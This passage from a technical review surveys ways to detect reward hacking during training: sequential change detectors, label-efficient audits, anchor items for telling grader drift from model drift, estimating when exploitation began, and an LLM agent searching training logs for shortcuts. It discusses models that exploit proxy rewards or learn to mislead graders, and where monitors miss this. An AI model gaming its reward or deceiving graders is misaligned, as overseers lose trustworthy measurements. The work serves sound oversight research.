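The chance of a false stop is 52% by the sixth audit and 97% by the twentieth. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the noise, so larger audits would not reduce them. With 100 win/loss labels per audit, occasional ties would lower them slightly. In the running example, the rule would still stop most runs well before the decline began at checkpoint 21. By contrast, the standard CUSUM has about a 4% risk of a false alarm over 40 healthy audits.

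Noise matters more when scores are rising or falling. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise's standard deviation to 0.05, about the standard error of 100 win/loss labels, EvalStop caught 88.9% of hacking runs with a false-positive rate of 7.2%. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.0%. They chose the two-fall rule over CUSUM because it is simple and easy to interpret. They say the main validation still missing is testing on real training records.

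### Auditing less while a run looks healthy

A fixed schedule uses as many labels on a run whose recent results are excellent as on one whose results are worrying. Variable sampling intervals are an alternative from quality control. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, proposed waiting briefly after a sample that shows some sign of a change and longer after one that shows none. For example, an auditor could check every fifth checkpoint until the win rate drops below a warning limit, then every checkpoint until it recovers or triggers the alarm.

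Amin and Miller (1993), in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals*, report that theoretical studies found these charts more efficient than charts with fixed intervals at detecting all but very large changes. The exception makes sense because a very large change triggers the alarm at the first sample after it, so taking the next sample sooner doesn't help.

Frequent switches between sampling intervals are a practical drawback, especially if each one means calling in graders at short notice. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* proposes basing the switching rules on runs of several samples, which considerably reduces the number of switches.

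Data-efficient change detection pauses audits for longer when the evidence for "no change" is stronger. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modify CUSUM so that the sum can go below zero. While the sum is negative, the auditor skips audits and adds a constant c to it at each checkpoint. Audits resume when the sum gets back to zero, so a more negative sum leads to a longer pause.

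To audit a fraction β of the checkpoints in a healthy run, the auditor can use the approximation

c ≈ β/(1 − β) · I₀,

where I₀ is the average evidence for "no change" from one healthy audit, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. For a chart tuned to a fall of one standard error, I₀ is 0.5. Skipping half the healthy audits thus requires c ≈ 0.5.

The nine invented audits from the control-chart section show how this works. The sum starts at zero and falls to −0.91 after 62 wins at checkpoint 21. The auditor skips checkpoints 22 and 23, during which the sum returns to zero, and resumes at checkpoint 24. The 51 wins there raise the sum to 1.34, and it stays positive until it passes the threshold of 5 at checkpoint 29, reaching 5.57. The ordinary CUSUM raises its alarm at the same checkpoint but needs nine audits instead of seven. Skipping half of the 20 healthy audits before the onset saves more,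 about 1,000 labels.

Skipping audits cannot make an alarm sound earlier, because the modified sum is never higher than the ordinary one on the same data. Skipping therefore makes false alarms rarer, and the auditor can lower the threshold to recover some speed. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the extra delay stays below a fixed limit however rare the auditor makes false alarms. In their simulations, the mean of normally distributed data rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Using half the observations before the change added only a small delay, while using a quarter added about six time steps. The method did considerably better than skipping half the observations at random.

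Banerjee and Veeravalli's earlier version, in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011), assumes a known probability that the change begins at any given step. The auditor updates the probability that the change has already begun, skips observations while that probability is below a lower threshold, and raises the alarm when it exceeds an upper one. This method used up to 70% fewer observations before the change, and its average detection delay was within 10% of the delay from observing everything. Developers rarely know the per-step probability for a training run, because the onset of hacking varies widely even between runs that differ only in their random seed.

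Both versions assume a sudden change of known size. On a ramp, skipping a few audits just after the onset should lose little evidence. If the alarm comes at the tenth audit of the decline, the first five audits supply only 14% of the evidence. A pause is more harmful when a shortcut spreads within a few checkpoints. The auditor can reduce the harm by capping how far below zero the sum can fall, which limits the number of consecutive skips. For normally distributed data, Banerjee and Veeravalli need such a cap to keep Lorden's worst-case delay finite, because a single extremely good result could otherwise cause a pause of any length.

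If developers save every checkpoint, the auditor can later grade outputs from any that the schedule skipped, so a pause in auditing only delays the evidence. Training runs have this advantage over factories.

### Choosing which outputs to label

When an audit samples outputs uniformly at random, many labels go to outputs whose grades an automatic judge could have predicted. Zhou and colleagues' method, Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs (SOLD), uses such a judge to choose which outputs to label. SOLD compares two versions of a model on a fixed pool of prompts.

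The outcome for a prompt is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise, so a prompt needs no label if both versions give the same answer. The mean outcome is the change in accuracy. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, and SOLD decides whether the change is an improvement of more than ε, a decline of more than ε, or negligible.

Before any labelling, an LLM judge estimates the probability of each outcome for every prompt. SOLD then applies prediction-powered estimation, which averages a judge's predictions over all prompts and corrects that average with the errors found on a labelled sample. The estimate from one labelled prompt is

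Z = M + (Y − m)/r,

where M is the judge's mean prediction over the whole pool, m is its prediction for this prompt, Y is the human label, and r is how often SOLD draws this prompt relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r prevents bias, because an error on a rarely drawn prompt has to represent all the occasions on which SOLD did not draw it.

SOLD runs four betting tests on these estimates. One can reject "no improvement beyond ε" and another can reject "no decline beyond ε". SOLD declares the change negligible only if the other two both reject their hypotheses. Each test rejects its hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% risk of a wrong decision. This threshold is twice the usual 1/α because, whatever the true change, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses.

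### Why minimum-variance sampling can be slow

Neyman allocation favours prompts about which the judge is least certain. It samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcome, as implied by the judge's probabilities. If those probabilities are correct, this gives the estimate the lowest possible variance for a fixed number of labels. However, a betting test that uses Neyman allocation can be slow when the judge is very confident, whether the judge is right or wrong.

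Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. For the first, the judge assigns a 99% probability to only the new version being correct and splits the remaining 1% equally between the other outcomes. For the second, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. Neyman allocation draws the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. But if the judge is wrong about the first prompt, the label can be almost 2 below the prediction, and dividing that difference by a small r makes the estimate extremely low.

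The gambler's wealth must not become negative whatever the label turns out to be, so the bet must be small enough to allow for that extreme estimate, even if it never occurs. In a pool with equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt and a tolerance of 0.05, the largest safe bet on an improvement is 0.16 with Neyman allocation and 0.65 with uniform sampling. Sampling each prompt in proportion to how far its label could fall below the prediction raises the limit to 0.95.

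SOLD chooses the sampling probabilities that should make wealth grow fastest, while keeping each prompt's probability at or above the minimum needed for the bet to be safe. It also includes some uniform sampling, so that labels can reveal errors in the judge's high-confidence judgments.

### What SOLD saved

Zhou and colleagues tested SOLD on simulated pools of 3,000 prompts and on two collections of real questions. All the methods in this table use the same betting tests, so they differ only in how they choose prompts and whether they use the judge's predictions. The numbers are averages relative to SOLD.

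| Sampling method | Labels needed in simulations | Labels needed on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform, with the judge's predictions | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform, without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the saving over plain uniform sampling comes from the judge's predictions. An auditor who wants a simpler procedure could sample prompts uniformly, correct the judge's average, and still get much of the saving.

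In the hardest simulated case, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy increased from 93.3% to 99.9%. By contrast, SOLD needed 1,535 labels with an 84.1% accurate judge and 518 with the most accurate one.

EVOUNA contains questions and five systems' answers to them, which human annotators marked as correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues replayed four updates, such as the change from ChatGPT to GPT-4, on two sets of questions with two tolerances each. The judge combined two language models and agreed with the annotators on 95.1% of answers. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of the 16 cases, counting a variant that recalibrates the judge as labels arrive. Uniform sampling without the judge took 2.39 times as many labels on average. In four cases, accuracy had improved by more than the tolerance, but exceeded it by at most 0.024. Labelling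 every prompt on which the answers differed would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD in those cases, because no method can save much when the true change is so close to the tolerance.

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark, so the gold labels came from an answer key. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, and the updates replaced open models such as Llama with newer or larger versions. SOLD with recalibration needed the fewest labels in all eight cases. No method reached a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 replays on the two collections.

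SOLD needs more labels when the judge is poor, but it still keeps wrong decisions within the 5% limit because the labels correct the judge's errors. This matters when auditing a drifting model, since the judge may share the proxy's flaws. When Zhou and colleagues made the simulated judge severely overconfident, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels without recalibration as with it. They also cite Dorner and colleagues' result that correcting a judge's predictions on a uniform sample saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

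### From two versions to a series of checkpoints

SOLD compares two versions and does not look for a change across a long series. Using it on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints could miss a steady decline. If accuracy fell by 0.01 per checkpoint and the tolerance were 0.05, the correct decision would be "negligible" every time, although the total fall over 20 checkpoints would be 0.20.

Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one avoids this problem. With the running example's decline, the drop since checkpoint 20 would exceed the tolerance from checkpoint 26 onward. But a Bonferroni correction for 40 such comparisons raises the required wealth from 40 to 1,600, which takes about twice as many draws to reach. Each comparison also starts without any evidence from the earlier ones.

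An auditor could instead base an e-detector's bets on the judge-corrected estimates, since an e-detector accumulates evidence across checkpoints. The judge would have to make its predictions for each checkpoint's outputs before the graders saw them, and every bet would have to be safe even for the worst possible label. Zhou and colleagues did not test this combination, so its detection delay on a training run is unknown.

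## How can a change in the model be told from a change in the graders?

An alarm shows that the audited scores have changed, but not why. The model may have become worse, or the measurement may have changed. New graders may have joined, the grading instructions may differ, or the same graders may have become stricter with practice. The latest audit may contain harder prompts, or the developer may have generated the outputs at a different temperature or length limit. If a language model supplies the gold labels, its provider may have replaced it with a new version. The detectors described so far cannot distinguish these causes. A change in measurement can also hide a real decline, for instance when a lenient grader joins just as quality starts to fall.

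### How much do graders and prompts move the scores?

A change of graders can shift scores by as much as the effect under study. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which reviewers scored in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw scores showed almost no improvement.

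Similarly, in a training audit, if a new grader awards wins ten percentage points less often and grades 40% of the outputs, the audited win rate falls by four points. In the running example, real drift takes four checkpoints to cause a fall that large.

A single correction for strictness may not be enough. The second reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. The second reviewer also reported critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for the first. The two disagreed mostly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on whether the video had frozen.

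Evidence on whether individual graders drift is mixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 annotators in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of a session, a small minority given that annotators are numbered past 2,500. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate was 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but steady within each batch. Trained graders may be more stable. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay raters who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The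 total effect was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points, although the company sells test-scoring services and has an interest in that result.

The prompt mix can also change. In Zhang and Esposito's data, software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, at about the time critical failures became more common. The recordings had no information about the job, so Zhang and Esposito could not determine how much of the increase in failures came from the new mix.

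An auditor who records each prompt's category can correct for this. Suppose the model wins on 70% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and an audit contains equal numbers of each. If hard prompts make up three quarters of the next audit, the overall win rate falls from 60% to 55% even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging the win rates of the two categories with the original equal weights gives 60% again. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint avoids the problem entirely, but has the drawbacks described earlier.

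### Using fixed items to check the judge

An anchor is an item that never changes and already has a trusted label. If a judge starts to score the anchors differently, the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li uses anchors to monitor AI products whose gold labels come from a strong LLM judge.

In the main configuration, a cheap judge scored every output and the strong judge scored a random 30%. One group of e-processes, the running measures of evidence introduced earlier, tested for a fall in the strong judge's scores, with a separate test for each combination of topic and grading criterion. A second group tested the judge itself. After every fifth output, the strong judge re-scored one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, and the monitor calculated

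g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

Scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, so g does too, as the betting method requires. The monitor compares g with its average for the original judge. For each criterion, one gambler bets that the gap has gone up and another bets that it has gone down. Five criteria therefore need ten gamblers, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times its initial wealth. This limits the risk of a false alarm from the anchors to at most 10%.

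A stricter judge lowers the scores of both new outputs and anchors, so the main alarm may come before the anchor alarm. Li therefore waits for a guard window of W outputs before blaming the system:

- If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or at most W outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet through the guard window, the verdict is "system".
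- If neither alarm comes, the verdict is "none".

A worse system cannot change the anchors, so as long as the judge stays the same, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10%, however long monitoring continues. The opposite error, blaming the system when the judge has changed, has no such limit. It occurs whenever the main alarm comes more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, so its frequency depends on how quickly the anchors provide evidence.

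### What the tests found

Li tested the monitor on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant responses, and on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and Li ran each condition with 60 random seeds.

The first test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer but smaller model that raised average scores by at most 0.07. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. Another table in the paper gives 97% for HelpSteer2, apparently because it excludes alarms before item 300, so two of the 60 detections were probably false alarms that came before the change. The median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, so the judge had to re-score about 100 anchors.

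This test could not produce a false "system" verdict from the judge change alone, because a lenient judge raises scores and the main monitor only tests for falls. A harsher judge is a better test of attribution. Li gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. The next table gives the number of runs with the correct verdict:

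| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for TL;DR, but its results table contains only 120 runs. In all the other runs, the monitor attributed the change to the system.

In half of these runs, the system had also become worse, and Li still counted "judge" as correct. A "judge" verdict therefore leaves open whether the model has also become worse. It means the main scores are unreliable until someone restores or recalibrates the judge.

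When only the system became worse, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in two runs on each dataset.

Too few anchors can lead to confident errors. In simulations where the judge's scores dropped by 0.25, a monitor with 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20th output, wrongly attributed the change to the system rather than the judge in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. The anchor alarm took more than 400 items to trigger, compared with 120 to 140 for the larger set, and the guard window was only 50 items.

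Li also ran two standard detectors on the same anchor scores. Each cell gives the rate for HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second:

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New judge version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-processes | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

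The rolling z-test is an example of peeking, and it raised its alarm before the change in 16 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 on TL;DR. Li used 60 unchanged streams to set the threshold for Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but usually missed the new judge version. Li seems to have used a single threshold for all the criteria, so the noisiest one may have made the test insensitive on the rest. This comparison is weak evidence against CUSUM charts in general, since a CUSUM was as fast as an e-detector in the running example.

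When quality fell mildly on only one topic and one criterion, a monitor that pooled all topics detected nothing in any run, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected the fall in 2% of runs at the 10% rate, about half at 20% and nearly three quarters at 30%. Li's anchor tests still pool all the topics, so they could miss a judge that changed on only one topic.

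### New judge versions can change more than the average

Large shifts between judge versions seem common. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version, the average score changed by more than chance would explain. The changes ranged from a fall of 133 points to a rise of 125. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect each of the four larger changes, but the smallest, a fall of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Raising a judge's sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved its average by no more than nine points.

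A provider can also withdraw a judge. This happened during Sunkavalli's study, and it would have prevented an auditor from re-scoring old outputs with the original judge. Keeping a local copy of an open-weight judge avoids both problems.

Comparing a grader's average scores can miss other kinds of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. The newer Qwen model was mainly more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of proposals, so it could hardly distinguish good proposals from bad ones, and no recalibration could fix that. The newer Gemma model was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, with an interval that included zero, but it was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

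A judge that changed like Gemma would exaggerate a real decline, because it would become stricter as outputs became weaker. Monitoring the average gap might not detect the change in the judge. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge is used. It tests first for bunched scores, then for changes in ranking, and last for a shift in the average. The measured shift also depends on the choice of anchors. On a set they built to include clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, Gemma appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter, nearly three times the shift on ordinary proposals.

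### Re-grading old outputs in a human audit

Human audits can use anchors in the same way. Scorers for NAEP, the US national school assessment, regrade some responses from earlier years, and comparing the old and new scores shows whether grading standards have changed. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a related practice, in which supervisors mix expert-scored responses into raters' regular work and retrain or dismiss raters whose scores differ too much from the experts'.

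For a training run, the auditor can keep a sample of early outputs and shuffle some of them into each later audit without marking them as old. The change in the audited mean then splits into two parts:

new outputs today − old outputs originally = (new outputs today − old outputs today) + (old outputs today − old outputs originally).

The first bracket estimates the change in the outputs, and the second estimates the change in the graders. Suppose the win rate was 0.60 in early audits and is now 0.50, and today's graders give the old outputs a win rate of 0.57. The graders then account for three points of the ten-point drop, provided their new strictness affects old and new outputs equally. With 100 outputs in each group, the standard errors are about 0.07 for the first bracket and 0.05 for the second, so the auditor needs several audits to split the drop reliably.

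Old outputs can reveal a change in grading, but not a change in prompts or sampling settings, because the developer generated them before that change. A saved checkpoint fills this gap. The auditor can generate new outputs from an early checkpoint with today's prompts and settings, then have people grade them in the same session as the rest:

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same old outputs, today's grades and original grades | Graders or instructions changed |
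| An early checkpoint's new and old outputs, both graded today | Prompts or sampling settings changed |
| The current and early checkpoints, same prompts and settings, both graded today | The model changed |

Win rates against a fixed reference answer remove part of the grader effect, because a grader who becomes stricter about everything will mark down both answers. But a grader who starts to prefer shorter answers can still change the win rate.

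Anchors can need nearly as many labels as the main audit. In the summarization study, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If two grades of the same output agree at that rate, the difference between a new grade and an old one has a standard deviation of √0.23 ≈ 0.48, almost the same as the noise in a new label. If graders' standards drift by 0.01 per audit, the formula from the label-budget section gives about 80 re-grades per audit to detect the drift by the tenth audit. Grading each anchor many times at the start would cut this to about 40, because only the new grade would then add noise.

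The anchors should be a random sample of early outputs. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe other designs, including one with equal numbers from each score category, which needs a different comparison. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time overall, but the 100 anchors are 50 original wins and 50 original losses. With 77% agreement, new grades would produce about 55 wins even if standards had not changed, because chance errors had made some outputs count as losses. An auditor who ignored this would wrongly conclude that the graders had become more lenient. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that the usual analysis of re-graded papers assumes the wrong sampling model.

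Having two graders score the same outputs helps to separate their individual standards. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two people grade part of every batch and that at least one person work on every batch. In their data, the gap between the two reviewers stayed between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations in all nine shared batches, so a constant correction was adequate for the overall trend but not for any single batch. Re-grading old outputs can reveal a drift that all the graders share, which overlap cannot distinguish from a change in the model.

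### Where people differ from an LLM judge

A person may recognise an anchor and repeat the earlier grade, which would hide a change in standards. An LLM judge in a fresh session won't remember it. Forty re-grades at each of 40 audits make 1,600, so a pool of 320 anchors would use each one five times, and five graders could each re-grade it once. Shuffling old outputs with new ones may not hide which are old if the model has developed an obvious new habit, such as praising its own answers.

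Disagreement on an anchor is also weaker evidence of change when the graders are people. The US education statistics agency, NCES, considers 60% exact agreement acceptable for a complex writing task scored on a six-point scale. The auditor should therefore test for a shift in average scores rather than treat individual changed grades as drift.

Graders' standards may also change for good reasons. If graders discover that many polished answers contain invented references, they will probably mark down old outputs that have the same fault. Li's rule would then return the verdict "judge", even though the new grades are more accurate. Li assumes the original human labels remain valid and recommends refreshing them periodically. In a human audit, the auditor would also have to re-grade a sample from earlier checkpoints under the new standard, because the old baseline no longer applies.

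Anchors are least useful when the graders haven't changed but the model has learned to mislead them. Early outputs won't contain the new trick, so their grades stay the same while new outputs receive higher grades than they deserve. Detecting this requires checking current outputs more closely. NAEP's supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work. At that rate, reviewers would check five labels in an audit of 100, and 200 labels over the whole run. They would need more time or expertise than the original graders, or the same trick might mislead them too.

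## What should follow an alarm, and which checkpoint is still sound?

An alarm indicates that quality has probably fallen, but not when the fall began. A developer needs to know both to return to a sound checkpoint. In the running example, the CUSUM raises its alarm at checkpoint 29, after the win rate has been falling for nine checkpoints, so going back one or two checkpoints would recover little of the lost quality.

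### Estimating the onset

The simplest estimate of the drift's onset is the checkpoint after the CUSUM was last at zero. If the auditor knows the mean before and after the change, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the onset that makes the observed audits most probable. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives it from the point where the cumulative log-likelihood ratio is lowest, which is where the CUSUM was last at zero.

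If the size of the change is unknown, the auditor can search over onsets and sizes together, as a GLR chart does. When the decline is gradual, searching for a ramp dates the onset better than searching for a sudden fall, as it did in the nine invented audits. Perry and Pignatiello found the same advantage on a Shewhart chart.

All these estimates are biased when an alarm triggers the calculation, because an alarm is most likely when chance has made recent results look bad. If the last few audits before the decline happen to be low, the CUSUM is already above zero when the decline begins. The alarm then comes sooner, and the estimated onset is too early.

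A gradual decline has the opposite effect. The first two falls in the running example, of one and two points, are smaller than the CUSUM's allowance of 2.45. If every audit matched its true win rate, the sum would stay at zero until checkpoint 22 and the estimated onset would be checkpoint 23, two checkpoints late. The formula also produces an estimate after a false alarm, when there is no onset to find.

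### A range of possible onsets

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, calculate a set of plausible onsets after an alarm from any detector. They first prove a limit on what such a set can promise. If a detector has a finite average run length, it will eventually give a false alarm in a healthy run, and no set of past checkpoints can contain an onset that hasn't happened. Their guarantee therefore covers only alarms that come at or after the onset:

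P(the set contains the onset | the alarm is not premature) ≥ 1 − α.

The method tests each candidate onset t against its rivals. If the change really came at t, the audits before t should look healthy and those from t onward should look degraded. Let Mₜ be the largest likelihood ratio against either half of that description, over all stretches of audits that end just before t or begin at t. The set keeps t if

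Mₜ < 2/(α·rₜ),

where rₜ is the probability that a healthy run would have no alarm before checkpoint t. The auditor can estimate rₜ by running the detector on simulated healthy audits.

For the running example, suppose the audits up to checkpoint 20 each contained 60 wins, and take α = 0.10. With the standard CUSUM, rₜ is about 0.97, so the limit is about 20.6. The CUSUM is tuned to a sudden fall of 4.9 points, which gives these results:

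- Checkpoint 16 is too early. The audits from 16 to 21 are 30 times more probable if the model was still healthy than if it had already degraded.
- Checkpoint 28 is too late. The audits from 22 to 27 are 42 times more probable if the model had already degraded.
- Every checkpoint from 17 to 27 stays in the set.

So the last sound checkpoint could be any from 16 to 26. A developer who wants to be safe would return to checkpoint 16 and repeat 13 checkpoints of training.

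A set this wide is typical. Saha and Ramdas simulated normal data whose mean rose by one standard deviation at observation 500. On average, the alarm came 13.2 observations after the change and the 90% set contained 12.2 candidates. Replacing the fixed limit with one from simulation reduced the average set size to 9.3. When the auditor knew only a range for each mean, the sets contained 15 to 24 candidates. An older method by Wu, which builds its set around the last zeros of the CUSUM, contained the true onset in 77–84% of cases instead of the intended 90%.

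The calculation for the running example assumes a sudden fall. If the win rate instead declines along a ramp, the early part still looks healthy, so the set may wrongly exclude the true onset as too early. An auditor who expects a ramp can instead keep every onset that makes the audit results at least one-seventh as probable as the best-fitting onset does. This gives roughly a 95% range. For the nine invented audits, the range is 18–24 if the win rate is known to fall by 0.01 per checkpoint. If the slope is unknown, the range widens to 8–26, because a slow decline that began early fits the data nearly as well as a faster one that began late.

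### Labelling more outputs from stored checkpoints

Since the developer has saved the checkpoints, graders can label more of their outputs after the alarm. The table shows how the range shrinks if every audit exactly matches its true win rate:

| Labels at each checkpoint | Range of onsets, slope known | Range of onsets, slope unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19–24 | 7–26 |
| 200 | 19–23 | 14–25 |
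| 400 | 20–22 | 17–23 |
| 1,600 | 21 | 20–22 |

Reaching 400 labels at each checkpoint from 16 to 29 takes 4,200 more labels, which is more than the original audits used in the whole run. They would cost about $67,000 at the lawyers' rate or $350 at the crowd workers' rate. The new labels played no part in triggering the alarm, so they don't share its bias. Graders should label outputs from all the checkpoints in one shuffled session, or a change in their standards could look like the start of drift.

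Dating the start of drift precisely is rarely worth that many labels when the goal is to choose a checkpoint. An error of two checkpoints lowers the win rate by at most 0.02 here, and by almost nothing near the peak of a slow curve. It takes fewer labels to choose a checkpoint before the whole range of possible dates and use a few hundred to confirm that it is sound.

### Searching the logs

A shortcut may be visible in a training log, but the log contains far more outputs than people could grade. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent to search the logs for the step at which exploitation began, and used it on the six runs in which their models exploited a planted bonus. The agent had access to the prompts, outputs, grading criteria and proxy scores, but not to the unbiased scores or any description of the bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, suggested what the shortcut might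 be, wrote programs to count how often it appeared, and then narrowed down the step at which it began to spread.

They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. They also tested two fixed monitors, which read the model's chain of thought and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step, and could not investigate further. The table gives the total distance between the estimated and reference onsets:

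| Detector | Total distance, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees proxy scores | 300 over three runs | 3 |

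The best total, 120 steps, averages 20 steps per run, and 82 of those steps came from the run with the format bonus, where the agent's date still fell within the range of reference dates. The reference onset is defined using chosen thresholds, so a distance of a few steps means little. The specialised agent did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, which suggests that the agent's tools and search procedure helped.

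These results apply to dating a failure after a run has ended. The agents read complete logs, including the late outputs in which the shortcut was obvious, with no limit on the number of tool calls. An agent monitoring a run in progress would have to recognise the shortcut while it was still rare. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly report a shortcut in a healthy run. When Wang and colleagues repeated a search, they averaged the dates from only the attempts that found something.

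A log search can still make human labels more useful by suggesting what graders should look for. In one run, the agent identified repeated phrases containing "empower" as the shortcut. People can recognise a shortcut fairly consistently once they have a definition. Five of the paper's authors rated it as absent, weak or dominant in 120 outputs without knowing the training step, and all five agreed on 85 of them. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. An auditor could give graders a similar definition and have them count the shortcut at each stored checkpoint. This should show when it spread, with fewer labels than the win rate would need.

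### Is the alarm real?

The chance that an alarm is false depends on how common drift is. Suppose a developer uses the standard CUSUM to monitor 100 runs, each with 40 checkpoints. If 50 of the runs drift as in the running example, it will raise about 49 correct alarms and 3 false ones. If only 5 runs drift, it will raise about 5 correct alarms and 4 false ones.

A fresh audit of the latest checkpoint is a cheap way to check an alarm. With 400 new labels, a one-sided 5% test confirms a decline if the observed win rate is below about 0.56. The true rate at checkpoint 29 is 0.51, so the test would confirm the decline about 98% of the time, while confirming only one false alarm in 20. The labels would cost $6,400 or $33 at the two rates used earlier. The test must exclude the 100 labels that triggered the alarm.

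The developer then has four main options. The costs below are for an alarm at checkpoint 29:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the alarm is late |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep an earlier checkpoint | Any improvement from the remaining 11 checkpoints | Computation spent since the onset |
| Return to checkpoint 16 and resume | 13 checkpoints of sound training | One more checkpoint to repeat for each checkpoint of delay |
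| Collect new labels and retrain the proxy | Labels, retraining and waiting time, although the labels may still improve the proxy | A model that may be hard to repair if training continues from it |
| Continue with closer audits | Extra labels | A further loss of 0.01 in the win rate per checkpoint |

Stopping makes sense if the run was nearly finished, and EvalStop's rule of keeping the best checkpoint automates this. Continuing makes sense only briefly, while graders finish the audit to confirm the alarm, because each new checkpoint may also have to be discarded.

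Rolling back restores quality but leaves the flaw in the proxy. If training resumes with the same reward, the model will probably exploit that flaw again, perhaps at a different time. A rollback therefore needs a second change, such as a stronger KL penalty, an earlier planned stop or a better proxy.

### What retraining the proxy achieves

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole RLHF cycle, each time with new comparisons of the latest model's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this limits overoptimization. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human graders. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, so four rounds used as many labels as the 40 audits in the running example.

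The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, they stayed positive at high KL however Wolf and colleagues combined the preference data. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version they tried.

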